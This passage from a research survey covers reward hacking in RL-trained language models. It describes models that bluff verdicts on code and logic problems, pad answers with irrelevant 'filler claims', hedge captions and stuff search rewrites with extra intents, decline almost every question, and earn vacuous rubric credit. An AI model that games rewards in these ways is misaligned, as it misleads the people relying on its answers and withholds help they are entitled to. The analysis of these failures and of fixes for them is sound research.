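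They did not try the schedule on code, where it might be harder to use. A generous phase at pr/b = 3 would first teach the model to call correct programs buggy, and nobody has shown how much a later cut would undo that.

### What collapsed models still represent

A model that calls every goal derivable may have lost the ability to tell derivable goals from underivable ones, or it may have stopped reporting the difference. To find out which, the researchers used a probe, the classifier of internal activity mentioned earlier. They fitted it on the depth-2 Datalog model before RL, using the activity at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. The probe distinguished derivable problems from underivable ones with 99% accuracy.

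They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed. The probe gives each problem a score, with higher scores meaning "derivable". In a random pair of one derivable and one underivable problem, the derivable one scored higher 92% to 99% of the time. These models still represented the difference between the two kinds of problem, although their answers no longer showed it, so missing information does not explain the bluffs. For the depth-3 models that collapsed, the figure was 90% to 95%.

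But the scores of underivable problems had risen. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable and was 51% to 73% accurate overall. A developer who relied on that cutoff to catch bluffing would have missed most of it. The probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when choosing a verdict. The researchers did not report probes of the code models, where some bluffs may be bugs the model failed to notice.

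### Small models and an unproved verdict that pays

The largest model had 3.8 billion parameters, and no training run lasted more than 200 steps. Each code result comes from a single run. The threshold could differ for larger models or for tasks with more than two possible verdicts.

The threshold may also differ under standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the spread of the group's rewards, as these experiments did not. In the group of eight above, if all six attempts succeed, the rewards differ by only 0.1, and the division changes each bluff's advantage from −0.075 to −1.73. If five succeed, the division changes it from +0.05 to only +0.15. Averaged over all outcomes, the bluffs' advantage would now be negative. The researchers calculate that for the depth-2 model the division would lower the threshold to about pr/b = 0.77 when r equals b, but they did not train a model this way.

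The reward also limits what the results show, since it is designed to reward unproved verdicts. This is unnecessary on Datalog, where the depth-2 model ended up 99% honest after the researchers set b to zero to sharpen it. On code, a model that answers CORRECT has no counterexample to show, and proving the program correct would require a formal specification. If CORRECT received no reward, the model would have no reason to give that answer. A developer can still reduce the problem by checking CORRECT verdicts against a good set of tests that the model cannot see.

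Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35B model to judge programs from programming contests. They first rewarded any verdict that agreed with the contest's official tests. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well by bluffing, which here meant rejecting programs without examining them. Its average use of testing tools fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once, while its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

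They then gave a reward of only 0.05 for a rejection that agreed with the official tests, and another 0.75 for an input that made the program fail. Smaller rewards for intermediate steps brought the total to 1. Accepting a program earned 1 only if the program passed the official tests. After this training, the model's verdicts on a separate set of contest programs were right 87% of the time, up from 71%, and it found working counterexamples for 63% of faulty programs, up from 41%. The official tests were also imperfect, since the model found a program with a full score that ran out of time when all 200,000 cows in a problem had the same strategy.

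Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 whenever the model accepted a faulty program. On hard problems, 81% of the programs it accepted with this penalty were correct, compared with 78% without it. But it recognized only 63% of the correct programs, down from 77%, so they left the penalty out.

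## Long factual answers graded claim by claim

A long answer such as a biography may contain forty claims, some true and some invented. To grade it, researchers use a language model to split it into short claims and check each one against evidence. The answer's factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. The model being graded can raise its precision without learning new facts by leaving out claims it is unsure of or adding claims that are hard to get wrong.

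### Splitting an answer into claims

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to biographies. Its system, FActScore, breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. For each fact, it retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge whether they support it. An answer's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. Every fact has equal weight, so if both are supported, "she was born in the nineteenth century" counts as much as "she was born in 1871".

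SAFE, which another group published in 2024, covers other subjects and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. As Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe it in *VERISCORE*, SAFE extracts claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, drops those it classifies as not worth checking, and searches for evidence on the rest. They found that it sometimes dropped claims it could have checked, and that it split text too finely. For example, it split a statement about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place."

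The VeriScore system extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. It keeps details such as dates and places attached to the event they describe. A language model then judges each claim against up to ten Google results. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results contradict it or don't settle it. When people checked 320 claims by hand, the search results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided, so most "unsupported" claims may be true. Some were undecided because they were too vague, such as a claim that a journal had published "a systematic review" on a topic, without saying which one. A model can therefore lose points for a vague claim if VeriScore extracts it, but not for a sentence with nothing to check.

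### Why precision favours few, safe claims

If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, its precision is F/T. Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the expected precision only if p is greater than F/T. If all nine claims in an answer are supported, a tenth cannot improve the score, and a doubtful one lowers it on average. An answer with only one claim, which is supported, gets the same score as an answer with fifty claims that are all supported.

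Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning, so a model could raise its precision by stopping earlier. They warned that their score favours models that decline often or write little. In their example, a biography of Mary I of England is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They therefore recommended reporting the number of facts and the share of prompts declined alongside the score. Two small models of the time, Alpaca and Vicuna, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca gave 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46.

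SAFE and VeriScore address this with a score called F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. Recall is the number of supported claims in the answer divided by K, capped at 1, and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 20, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 9 scores 0.62, and one with 27 out of 30 scores 0.95. But the score counts every supported claim equally, however little it adds. *Core* (2024) suggested that a model could inflate its factual precision by stating obvious facts or by repeating the ones it was most sure of.

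Training can make answers much shorter. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer a reward of 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 if it did not, and subtracted up to 0.2 if the answer contained little information. A bare but correct answer therefore earned 0.8. A detailed answer could earn 1, so it needed more than an 80% chance of being entirely right to earn more on average than a bare answer that was certain to be correct. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 11 claims has about an 80% chance of being entirely right, and one with 30 claims has about a 55% chance.

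The table shows what happened to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Questions | Training | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| LongFact | After | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| Biographies | Before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Biographies | After | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |

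The model made far fewer errors but also about half as many true claims. Some of the drop on biographies came from refusals, since the trained Qwen models declined to answer about 30% of those questions. Wang and colleagues call the very brief answers an "evasive strategy" and tried two other ways to prevent them. Rewarding answers that seemed more informative than the original model's barely changed the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims increased it but gave the lowest accuracy of the variants they compared.

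### Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to solve this problem at Meta with a reward in three parts. They first posted the paper in 2025 and revised it in 2026. An answer in the wrong format earns −1, and any other answer earns

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The third rewards relevance, with B equal to 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

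The table compares two answers, leaving aside the relevance part.

| λ | 9 true claims of 9 | 27 true claims of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.20 |

The longer answer scores higher once λ is above about 0.028. A reader might well prefer it because it contains three times as many true claims, but it also contains three unsupported ones.

The relevance part addresses a problem seen in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were "not readily available". It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for precision and detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

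The team had Llama 4 write 7,000 training questions that resembled real users' requests for facts. For each of 3,000 questions, they sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest precision. They then trained it with GRPO on the other 4,000 questions, sampling four answers to each. VeriScore took about two minutes to grade an answer, which is too slow for this kind of training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

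The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it had no separate reward for detail. The table compares it with the original model on six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Benchmark | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: questions calling for several paragraphs | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
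| FAVA: questions needing several sources | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact: users' factual instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography: people with Wikipedia pages | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard: difficult questions that people vetted | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard: difficult questions from chatbot logs | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
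| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

Precision rose on every benchmark without any loss of detail. Factory-Hard had the largest increase in the number of supported claims but the lowest win rate, so more supported claims did not always make a better answer.

The researchers also tried DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance. They used only pairs of similar length, because the more accurate answer is usually shorter and the model would otherwise learn to be brief. DPO raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

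### True claims that do not answer the question

Chen and colleagues then trained models with different parts of the reward. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
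| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

These results do not quite fit Chen and colleagues' warning that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. The model they rewarded for precision alone gave more supported claims than the original, 30.0 against 23.5. Its answers were worse because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding the reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%. The researchers found that these answers contained general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

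The warning does fit an earlier stage of training. After the model imitated the most precise of its ten answers, its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. RL started from that model and brought the number back up.

The formula, F/(T + 1), may explain this. An extra claim raises the score on average if its chance of being right is greater than the current score. Precision after the imitation stage was about 56%, so almost any claim that was more likely to be right than the model's average claim was worth adding. A nearly certain claim is always worth adding. An answer with 9 true claims out of 9 scores 0.900, and a tenth true claim raises this to 0.909. Leaving out doubtful claims and adding safe ones both raise the score, and a general fact about immigration law is safer than a specific one about Leon Wildes.

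Such a claim may be specific about immigration law, but it rules out nothing about Wildes, so it is as uninformative as an empty claim to someone who asked only about him. Counting supported claims therefore does not measure how much the reader learns from an answer.

The relevance part corrected much of this. With λ = 0, it raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. But when the researchers increased λ to 0.1, the model wrote 44.2 supported claims per answer and the win rate fell below 50% again. They consider both λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 reasonable, depending on how much extra information a user wants.

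One of the paper's examples shows both honest restraint and padding. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and a yearly number of emergency visits. The trained model left out both, as a careful writer would if unsure. But it added that the hospital "offers a broad spectrum of medical specialties", which is true of most large hospitals.

All the ratings were automated. The original 8-billion-parameter model was the judge during training, and the final ratings came from GPT-4o and the standard version of VeriScore. Using different models for training and evaluation makes it less likely that the gains come from one judge's biases. But both stages relied on VeriScore's method, so they could miss the same errors.

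### Reruns by other teams

In *Only Say What You Know* (2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues trained four models with a VeriScore-based reward modelled on Meta's. They also tested the reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). That reward is all-or-nothing, like that of Wang and colleagues, but adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The table shows average F1@K scores, out of 100, on five benchmarks.

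| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |

The gain was clear only for Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to the model family Meta used. Both rewards gave similar results on each model, so the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of reward. Llama's score fell to 24.2 when it was trained to abstain instead, because an answer without supported claims scores zero.

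In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result. They tried to reproduce five methods, first in each paper's own set-up and then on a common benchmark. For the benchmark, they applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training only a small set of added weights. The table shows results on 490 biographies. For the last column, they used a language model to filter out claims irrelevant to the prompt.

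| Model | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Meta's method | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method gave a significant overall improvement over the original model. After the relevance filter, Meta's method had a small but significant gain on biographies, with F1@K rising from 0.325 to 0.342. The only other significant gain was in FAITH's filtered precision, which came from answers that were usually one or two words long.

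The rerun is weak evidence against Meta's method because it used only 400 of about 3,700 training steps, or 11%. It ran on three graphics processors, whereas Meta used 40 for training and 32 for the checker. The reward hardly rose during those steps, and Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one. In a first run under Meta's protocol, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper. Amatya and colleagues say that the run tests a tenth of the training budget, not the method. The larger gain that Luo and colleagues found on Llama-3.1-8B also suggests that the published improvement was not due to chance.

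Some other results held up in the original set-ups. The checkpoint that FactAlign's developers released made 19% fewer unsupported claims than its starting model and 6% more supported ones, so the improvement did not come from shortening its answers. FLAME's gain in precision also held up, but its reported ability to preserve helpfulness did not. Its answers won 37.7% of comparisons with those of a conventionally trained model, versus 51.2% in the original paper.

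### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues call claims that are true but irrelevant to the prompt "filler claims", and found many in the answers from Meta's method. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named several other designers. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward. Asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.

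A plain "I don't know" contains no claims, so its precision score is 0/(0 + 1) = 0. But if the model admits that it doesn't know the person and then talks about something else, it can earn nearly the full reward. These examples come from a first run that left out the relevance part of the reward by mistake. In a second run that included it, the reward still rose with the number of filler claims, because relevance could add at most 0.1.

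Such claims also appeared without this reward. In the second run, 36% of the biographies contained filler, the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. The highest was 46%. The original model gave about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, compared with 1.1 after training with Meta's method. On AlpacaFact questions, it gave 4.0 before training and 4.4 after. The rerun therefore shows that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that it taught the model to produce much more of it. Meta's own full-length runs are better evidence of that, because the win rate fell as the number of true claims grew.

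The automatic relevance filter was also too strict. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Among the claims they both labeled the same way, they agreed with 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The true amount of filler is therefore probably smaller than the filter's results suggest.

Repetition also inflated the count, as *Core* had suggested. In one biography, VeriScore gave separate credit for two nearly identical statements that a woman was a community leader.

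VeriScore also rejected some claims by mistake. The two checkers agreed with 97% of its decisions that a claim was supported, but only 65% of its decisions that one was not. If search results don't confirm a true but obscure detail, that detail lowers the reward as much as an invented one would. This gives a model another incentive to stick to widely known facts.

### One-word answers and refusals

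FAITH's answers were short because its developers built its training data from question-answering sets in which the right answer is usually a word or a short phrase. After the model had imitated these, its biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3, and RL left them at that length. Precision was a poor guide to this change because it depended on how answers without any claims were scored. On AlpacaFact, FAITH's precision was 10% when Amatya and colleagues counted those answers as zero, and 78% when they left them out.

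KnowRL shows how a score can improve because a model stops answering. Its reward is 2 for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If a model has probability p of being right, answering gets an average reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so declining gets a higher reward when p is below 2/3. A small model's chance of being right is far below that on SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions.

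Amatya and colleagues tested the model that KnowRL's developers had released on 500 SimpleQA questions:

| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The developers had reported a smaller rise in accuracy, from 1.9% to 4.6%. Accuracy rose in both tests because it leaves out refusals, so the rise does not show that the trained model knew more. In this test, the trained model gave two correct answers instead of nine, but it also gave 33 wrong answers instead of 440, and declining may well be right for a model that knows so little.

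The reward led to refusals in some training runs but not others. In four of the team's own runs, the model declined at least 97% of questions by the final fifth of training. Each of the four either skipped the initial imitation stage or used the higher learning rate in the released code. In a run with the imitation stage and the paper's learning rate, the model declined about 0.2% of questions.

On the common benchmark, KnowRL instead wrote more claims per biography than the original model, and a smaller share of them were supported. Its reward is designed for short answers in a set format and relies on evidence found by searching Wikipedia for page titles. On open requests, the model did not use that format and there was no title to search for, so most of the reward did not measure whether the answer was true.

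## Image captions and search queries that hedge

A detailed image caption makes many claims about one picture, such as what objects it shows, how many there are and what a sign says. As with biographies, a reward for factual precision can favour a caption that says less. But a checker with access to the picture can also detect when the caption omits something or describes a plainly red car as "possibly red".

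*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of the problem. A common measure of hallucination is the share of objects named in a caption that are not in the picture. If a picture contains eight objects, a caption that names only two of them gets a perfect score, while one that names six and invents a seventh does not. The researchers therefore combine precision and recall, as F1@K does for long answers. Recall here is the share of the picture's objects that the caption names. The short caption then scores 0.40 and the longer one 0.80.

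Training with this reward cut the share of captions with an invented object from 59.1% to 17.8%. The share of objects in the pictures that the captions named fell only slightly, from 71.3% to 70.2%. When the researchers added cautionary instructions to the prompt instead of training with the reward, 45.1% of captions still contained an invented object, and the captions named 63.1% of the objects in the pictures.

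A score that counts objects doesn't measure anything else in a caption. One caption from the trained model ends with a "serene and focused atmosphere", which can't be checked against a list of objects. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) addresses such filler by counting a claim as correct only if it is true of the picture and refers to something a person could point to. It also withholds the part of the reward for good writing if a caption is much shorter or much longer than a reference caption, since extra length can raise recall.

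Rewarding detail too much also causes problems. Ye and colleagues tested CapRL-3B, which another group had trained to write captions that let a text-only model answer questions about the picture. Its captions were three times as long as its base model's. They led to more correct answers (82.6% versus 70.0%) but did worse when judges compared whole captions.

### One score for the whole caption

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) treats hedging as a way to game the reward. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, to imitate captions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written for 2 million images. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 of those images, sampling eight captions for each and using Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

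In the baseline runs, the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. It had a reference caption by Gemini in one run and only the picture in the other. Its instructions were to penalize hedging when the picture was clear, but also to penalize invented details more than omissions.

The researchers measured both kinds of error on 160 images with captions written by people. Gemini compared each model's caption with the human one and checked any contradiction or extra claim against the picture. A claim counted as invented only if the picture contradicted it, so true extra details were not penalized. Facts in the human caption that the model left out counted as missing. Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's decisions and found 87% correct.

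When the reward was a single score, invented details quickly became less common, but the captions became much shorter and left out many more facts. Both effects were stronger when the judge had no reference caption. On a public captioning benchmark, the average score fell from 69.5 before RL to 67.9 with a reference and 65.8 without one. The score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 37.0 with a reference and 31.1 without one.

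Poorer vision probably does not explain the decline, because the average score on five visual question-answering tests rose from 58.2 before RL to 61.3 and 60.1 after it. The models may therefore have left out details they could have given.

Omissions are hard to notice without a reference caption. When Gemini compared one model's captions with human captions, it found 0.80 missing facts and 1.52 invented ones per caption. Without the human captions, it found only 0.44 and 0.97. If a judge overlooks nearly half of the omissions, a model loses little reward by leaving details out.

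### Counting errors on both sides

*ClaimDiff-RL* replaces a single score with a list of differences between the model's caption and Gemini's reference caption. A judge checks both sides of each difference against the picture, so it can also find errors in the reference. Style errors have a weight of 1, omissions 1.25 and false claims 1.6. Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, similarly split video captions into claims and check each one.

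The table shows how this might work for a photograph of a café.

| Detail | Model's caption | Reference caption | What the picture shows | Model's error | Reference's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awning | Green | Red | Red | 1.6 | 0 |
| Dog under a table | Not mentioned | Mentioned | A dog | 1.25 | 0 |
| Chairs | Four | Three | Four | 0 | 1.6 |
| Light | Bright | Sunny | Either description fits | 0 | 0 |

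Let A be the total for the model's errors, B the total for the reference's errors and D the number of differences. The researchers tested two rewards:

- relative reward: 1/2 − (A − B)/(2 × 1.6 × D)
- reward based on the model's errors alone: 1 − A/(1.6 × D)

Here A = 2.85, B = 1.6 and D = 4, so the relative reward is 0.40 and the other is 0.55. If the model also mentioned a bicycle that the reference had missed, the rewards would rise to 0.50 and 0.64, so silence is no longer the safest choice. But any true detail that adds a difference can reduce the weight of the model's errors in this way, so these rewards could also encourage trivial additions.

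With the relative reward, the average score on the public benchmark rose from 69.5 to 71.5, and the score for stating the number of objects rose from 44.1 to 49.8, slightly above Gemini's own 48.5. When the reward counted only the model's errors, the average barely changed, at 69.3. The public benchmark is useful evidence because Gemini wrote the reference captions, served as the judge in training and counted the errors on the 160 images. Counts from another judge, GPT-5.2, correlated only moderately with Gemini's, at 0.54 for inventions and 0.33 for omissions.

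The weights determine how much a model gains by guessing. Suppose the reference mentions a detail that the model is unsure of. The penalty for leaving it out is 1.25, while the expected penalty for guessing is 1.6 times the chance of being wrong. If we ignore how a right guess changes the list of differences, guessing is better when it has more than a 22% chance of being right. The table gives this threshold for each set of weights the researchers tried with the relative reward.

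| Weights for style errors, omissions and false claims | Guessing pays above | Inventions per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, a wrong guess carries no larger penalty than an omission, so even a very unlikely guess is worth making. This setting gave the fewest omissions and the most inventions.

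### Making hedges costly

A model could still try to avoid errors by describing the awning as "red or green". The judge's instructions therefore treat a hedge as an error when the picture clearly supports a definite claim. If the judge classifies "red or green" as a false claim, the model receives the same penalty as for naming the wrong color, whereas naming the right color would bring no penalty.

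Hedging is acceptable if the picture is unclear to the judge, but the model being trained may see less than the judge does. If the model can't tell red from green in a dark photograph but Gemini, the judge, can, the model loses reward for an honest hedge.

The researchers also give a neutral reward to any caption for which the judge finds no differences from the reference. Otherwise, a reward based only on the model's errors could give full marks to a short, bland caption that contains nothing for the judge to dispute. This rule matters less for the relative reward, which is already 1/2 when neither side has any errors. A caption that matches a perfect reference in every detail also gets only the neutral reward. The researchers report no separate test of this rule.

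Finally, they count hedges with a fixed list of patterns. The list includes "possibly", "seems", "might be", "roughly" and "hard to tell", as well as alternatives such as "A or B" when they concern things like objects, colours or numbers. A caption may contain one hedge for every full 90 words without penalty. Beyond this quota, its reward is multiplied by

exp(−c × excess), with c = 0.1

where the excess is the number of hedges above the quota. A caption of 200 words may have two. If it has five, the excess is three and the reward falls by 26%, for example from 0.60 to 0.44.

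Unlike the judge, this formula doesn't take the picture into account, so it penalizes an honest fourth hedge in the caption of a blurred photograph as much as an evasive one. A model could also add another hedge without penalty by writing 90 more words.

### Testing the hedge penalty

The researchers tested this penalty on its own, using the relative reward and the middle set of weights. Without it, the model used 1.75 hedges per 100 words, or about one every 57 words. With it, the rate was 0.89 per 100 words, or about one every 112, which is close to what the quota allows.

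This shows that the penalty reduces hedging, but not that RL caused the hedging, because the paper does not give the rate before RL. The test also does not show how much the judge's rule against hedges contributed, since that rule applied in both runs.

The penalty made the captions more definite, but it is unclear whether it made them more accurate. If most of the hedges had protected the model from errors, removing half of them should have led to more false claims. On the 160 images, inventions instead fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, while missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. (The figures without the penalty come from the test of the weights, which did not use it.) On 3,000 other images, the model's captions went from having 0.52 more errors than Gemini's to 0.68 more. These changes are small and may be due to chance.

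### Queries that name several intents

A model can also learn to hedge when its reward doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. *CoRe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in a search engine for short videos. (It is unrelated to the 2024 paper *Core* on factual precision.) A 7-billion-parameter model rewrites a user's search query, taking into account the last video they watched. If someone watches a video about pruning roses and then searches for "roses", a specific rewrite would be "how to prune roses".

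Nobody can say for certain which rewrite is correct, so the researchers based the reward on what users did. The search engine's relevance model scores how well a rewrite matches videos that users tended to click, videos they tended to ignore and five random videos. If P, N and Q are the average scores for these groups, the reward is

(P^1.1 / N) × (P / Q)^0.05

within fixed limits. For each search, the researchers sampled 30 rewrites and trained the model to prefer the two with the highest rewards to the two with the lowest.

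The model learned to append clauses that named several possible intents, much like "how to prune roses, rose varieties, rose bouquets". According to Wen and colleagues, the reward encouraged this because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to rewrites that shared more words with a video, and because the clicked videos typically covered more intents than the ignored ones. Extra keywords therefore raised P and left N almost unchanged. If P rises by 10% and the other scores stay the same, the reward rises by nearly 12%.

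The search engine also cut off each rewrite after 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and the relevance model received only the truncated text. A rewrite could therefore exceed the limit without losing reward.

The problem did not show up in the reward, which kept improving. The researchers noticed it during a pilot, when a separate monitor showed rewrites getting longer and more of them reaching the limit. They then multiplied the reward by (25/L)^0.05 for rewrites longer than 25 tokens, where L is the length, and by 0.98 for those that the limit cut off. A rewrite that reaches the limit loses only about 3% of its reward, but training compares rewrites of the same query, so a small penalty can change which ones count as the best.

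To test the penalty, the researchers trained the model twice on the same week of data:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Rewrites cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Average score for clicked videos (P) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Reward, including the penalty | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The shorter rewrites scored higher on clicked videos, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra intents raised this score. Perhaps the added clauses helped only some rewrites. The total reward rose by about 1.3%, roughly what we would expect from fewer penalties alone. Wen and colleagues don't report how many rewrites named several intents, so the test shows that the penalty made rewrites shorter, not that it made them more specific.

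Hedging improves the reward for both captions and search queries by leaving more possibilities open. A caption that says "red or green" avoids a penalty that "red" might get, because it is true in more situations. Listing several possible intents in a query gains credit because each extra intent can match more videos, and nobody checks whether the user wanted all of them.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions in a video. The model learned to list many emotion words, because each one was another chance to match the right answer and synonyms were not penalized. Its developers also added a length penalty.

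The right remedy depends on what the checker can see. A judge with the picture can penalize "red or green" when the awning is clearly red and accept it when the photograph is too dark to tell, whereas a length penalty applies in both cases. Someone who searches for "roses" may be interested in both varieties and bouquets, and a rewritten query that covers both would then accurately reflect the information available to the search engine. A length penalty would still lower its score as much as that of an equally long rewrite that adds intents only to get more matches.

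## Judges that give credit for empty assurances

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses a medical case to show what can go wrong when one language model grades another's answer. A patient with a stent asks how often to attend checkups and whether the schedule depends on the region. The answering model replies that guidelines differ between regions, but it gives no schedule and does not ask where the patient lives. The judging model nevertheless gives the answer credit for asking about the patient's location.

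The judge was working through a rubric, a list of weighted requirements for one prompt. Developers use rubrics to train models on questions, such as requests for medical advice, that have no single right answer for a program to check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge decides whether the answer meets each requirement, and the reward is the weight of the requirements met divided by the weight of all the requirements. Avoiding something harmful also counts as meeting a requirement.

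A rubric for the stent question might look like this:

| Requirement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks where the patient lives | 3 |
| Gives a usual interval between checkups | 4 |
| Lists symptoms that call for an earlier visit | 2 |
| Does not tell the patient to stop their medicine | 1 |

An answer that mentions regional differences and lists the symptoms meets the last two requirements and should earn 0.3. If the judge also credits it with asking where the patient lives, it earns 0.6.

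### Awards that survive without the content

Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. Three stronger models then graded the trained model's answers to new prompts, and a requirement counted as met only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the stronger judges' scores fell.

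Fan and Yoon attribute part of this gap to "vacuous credit", which a judge gives when an answer completely omits the required information or action. The judge is wrong about what the answer contains, unlike the proof checker that passed "ensures true", which was right about the specification.

To test how much the credit depended on content, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. One version kept the generic statements but removed everything that could satisfy a particular requirement. The other kept the required content but removed the generic statements. The table shows how often each version still received credit.

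| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Answers lost their award more often when the required content was deleted than when filler was deleted, but only by 11 percentage points with the weaker judge and 25 with the stronger one. Some of the answers may have lacked that content from the start, because they were selected using the training judge's decisions. In those cases the original award would already have been false, and the deletion would have changed little.

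### One false award in a group

A false award also affects the other answers in a GRPO group, because training compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a model gives four answers to the stent question, graded with the rubric above.

| Answer | Reward with the false award | Difference from average | Correct reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
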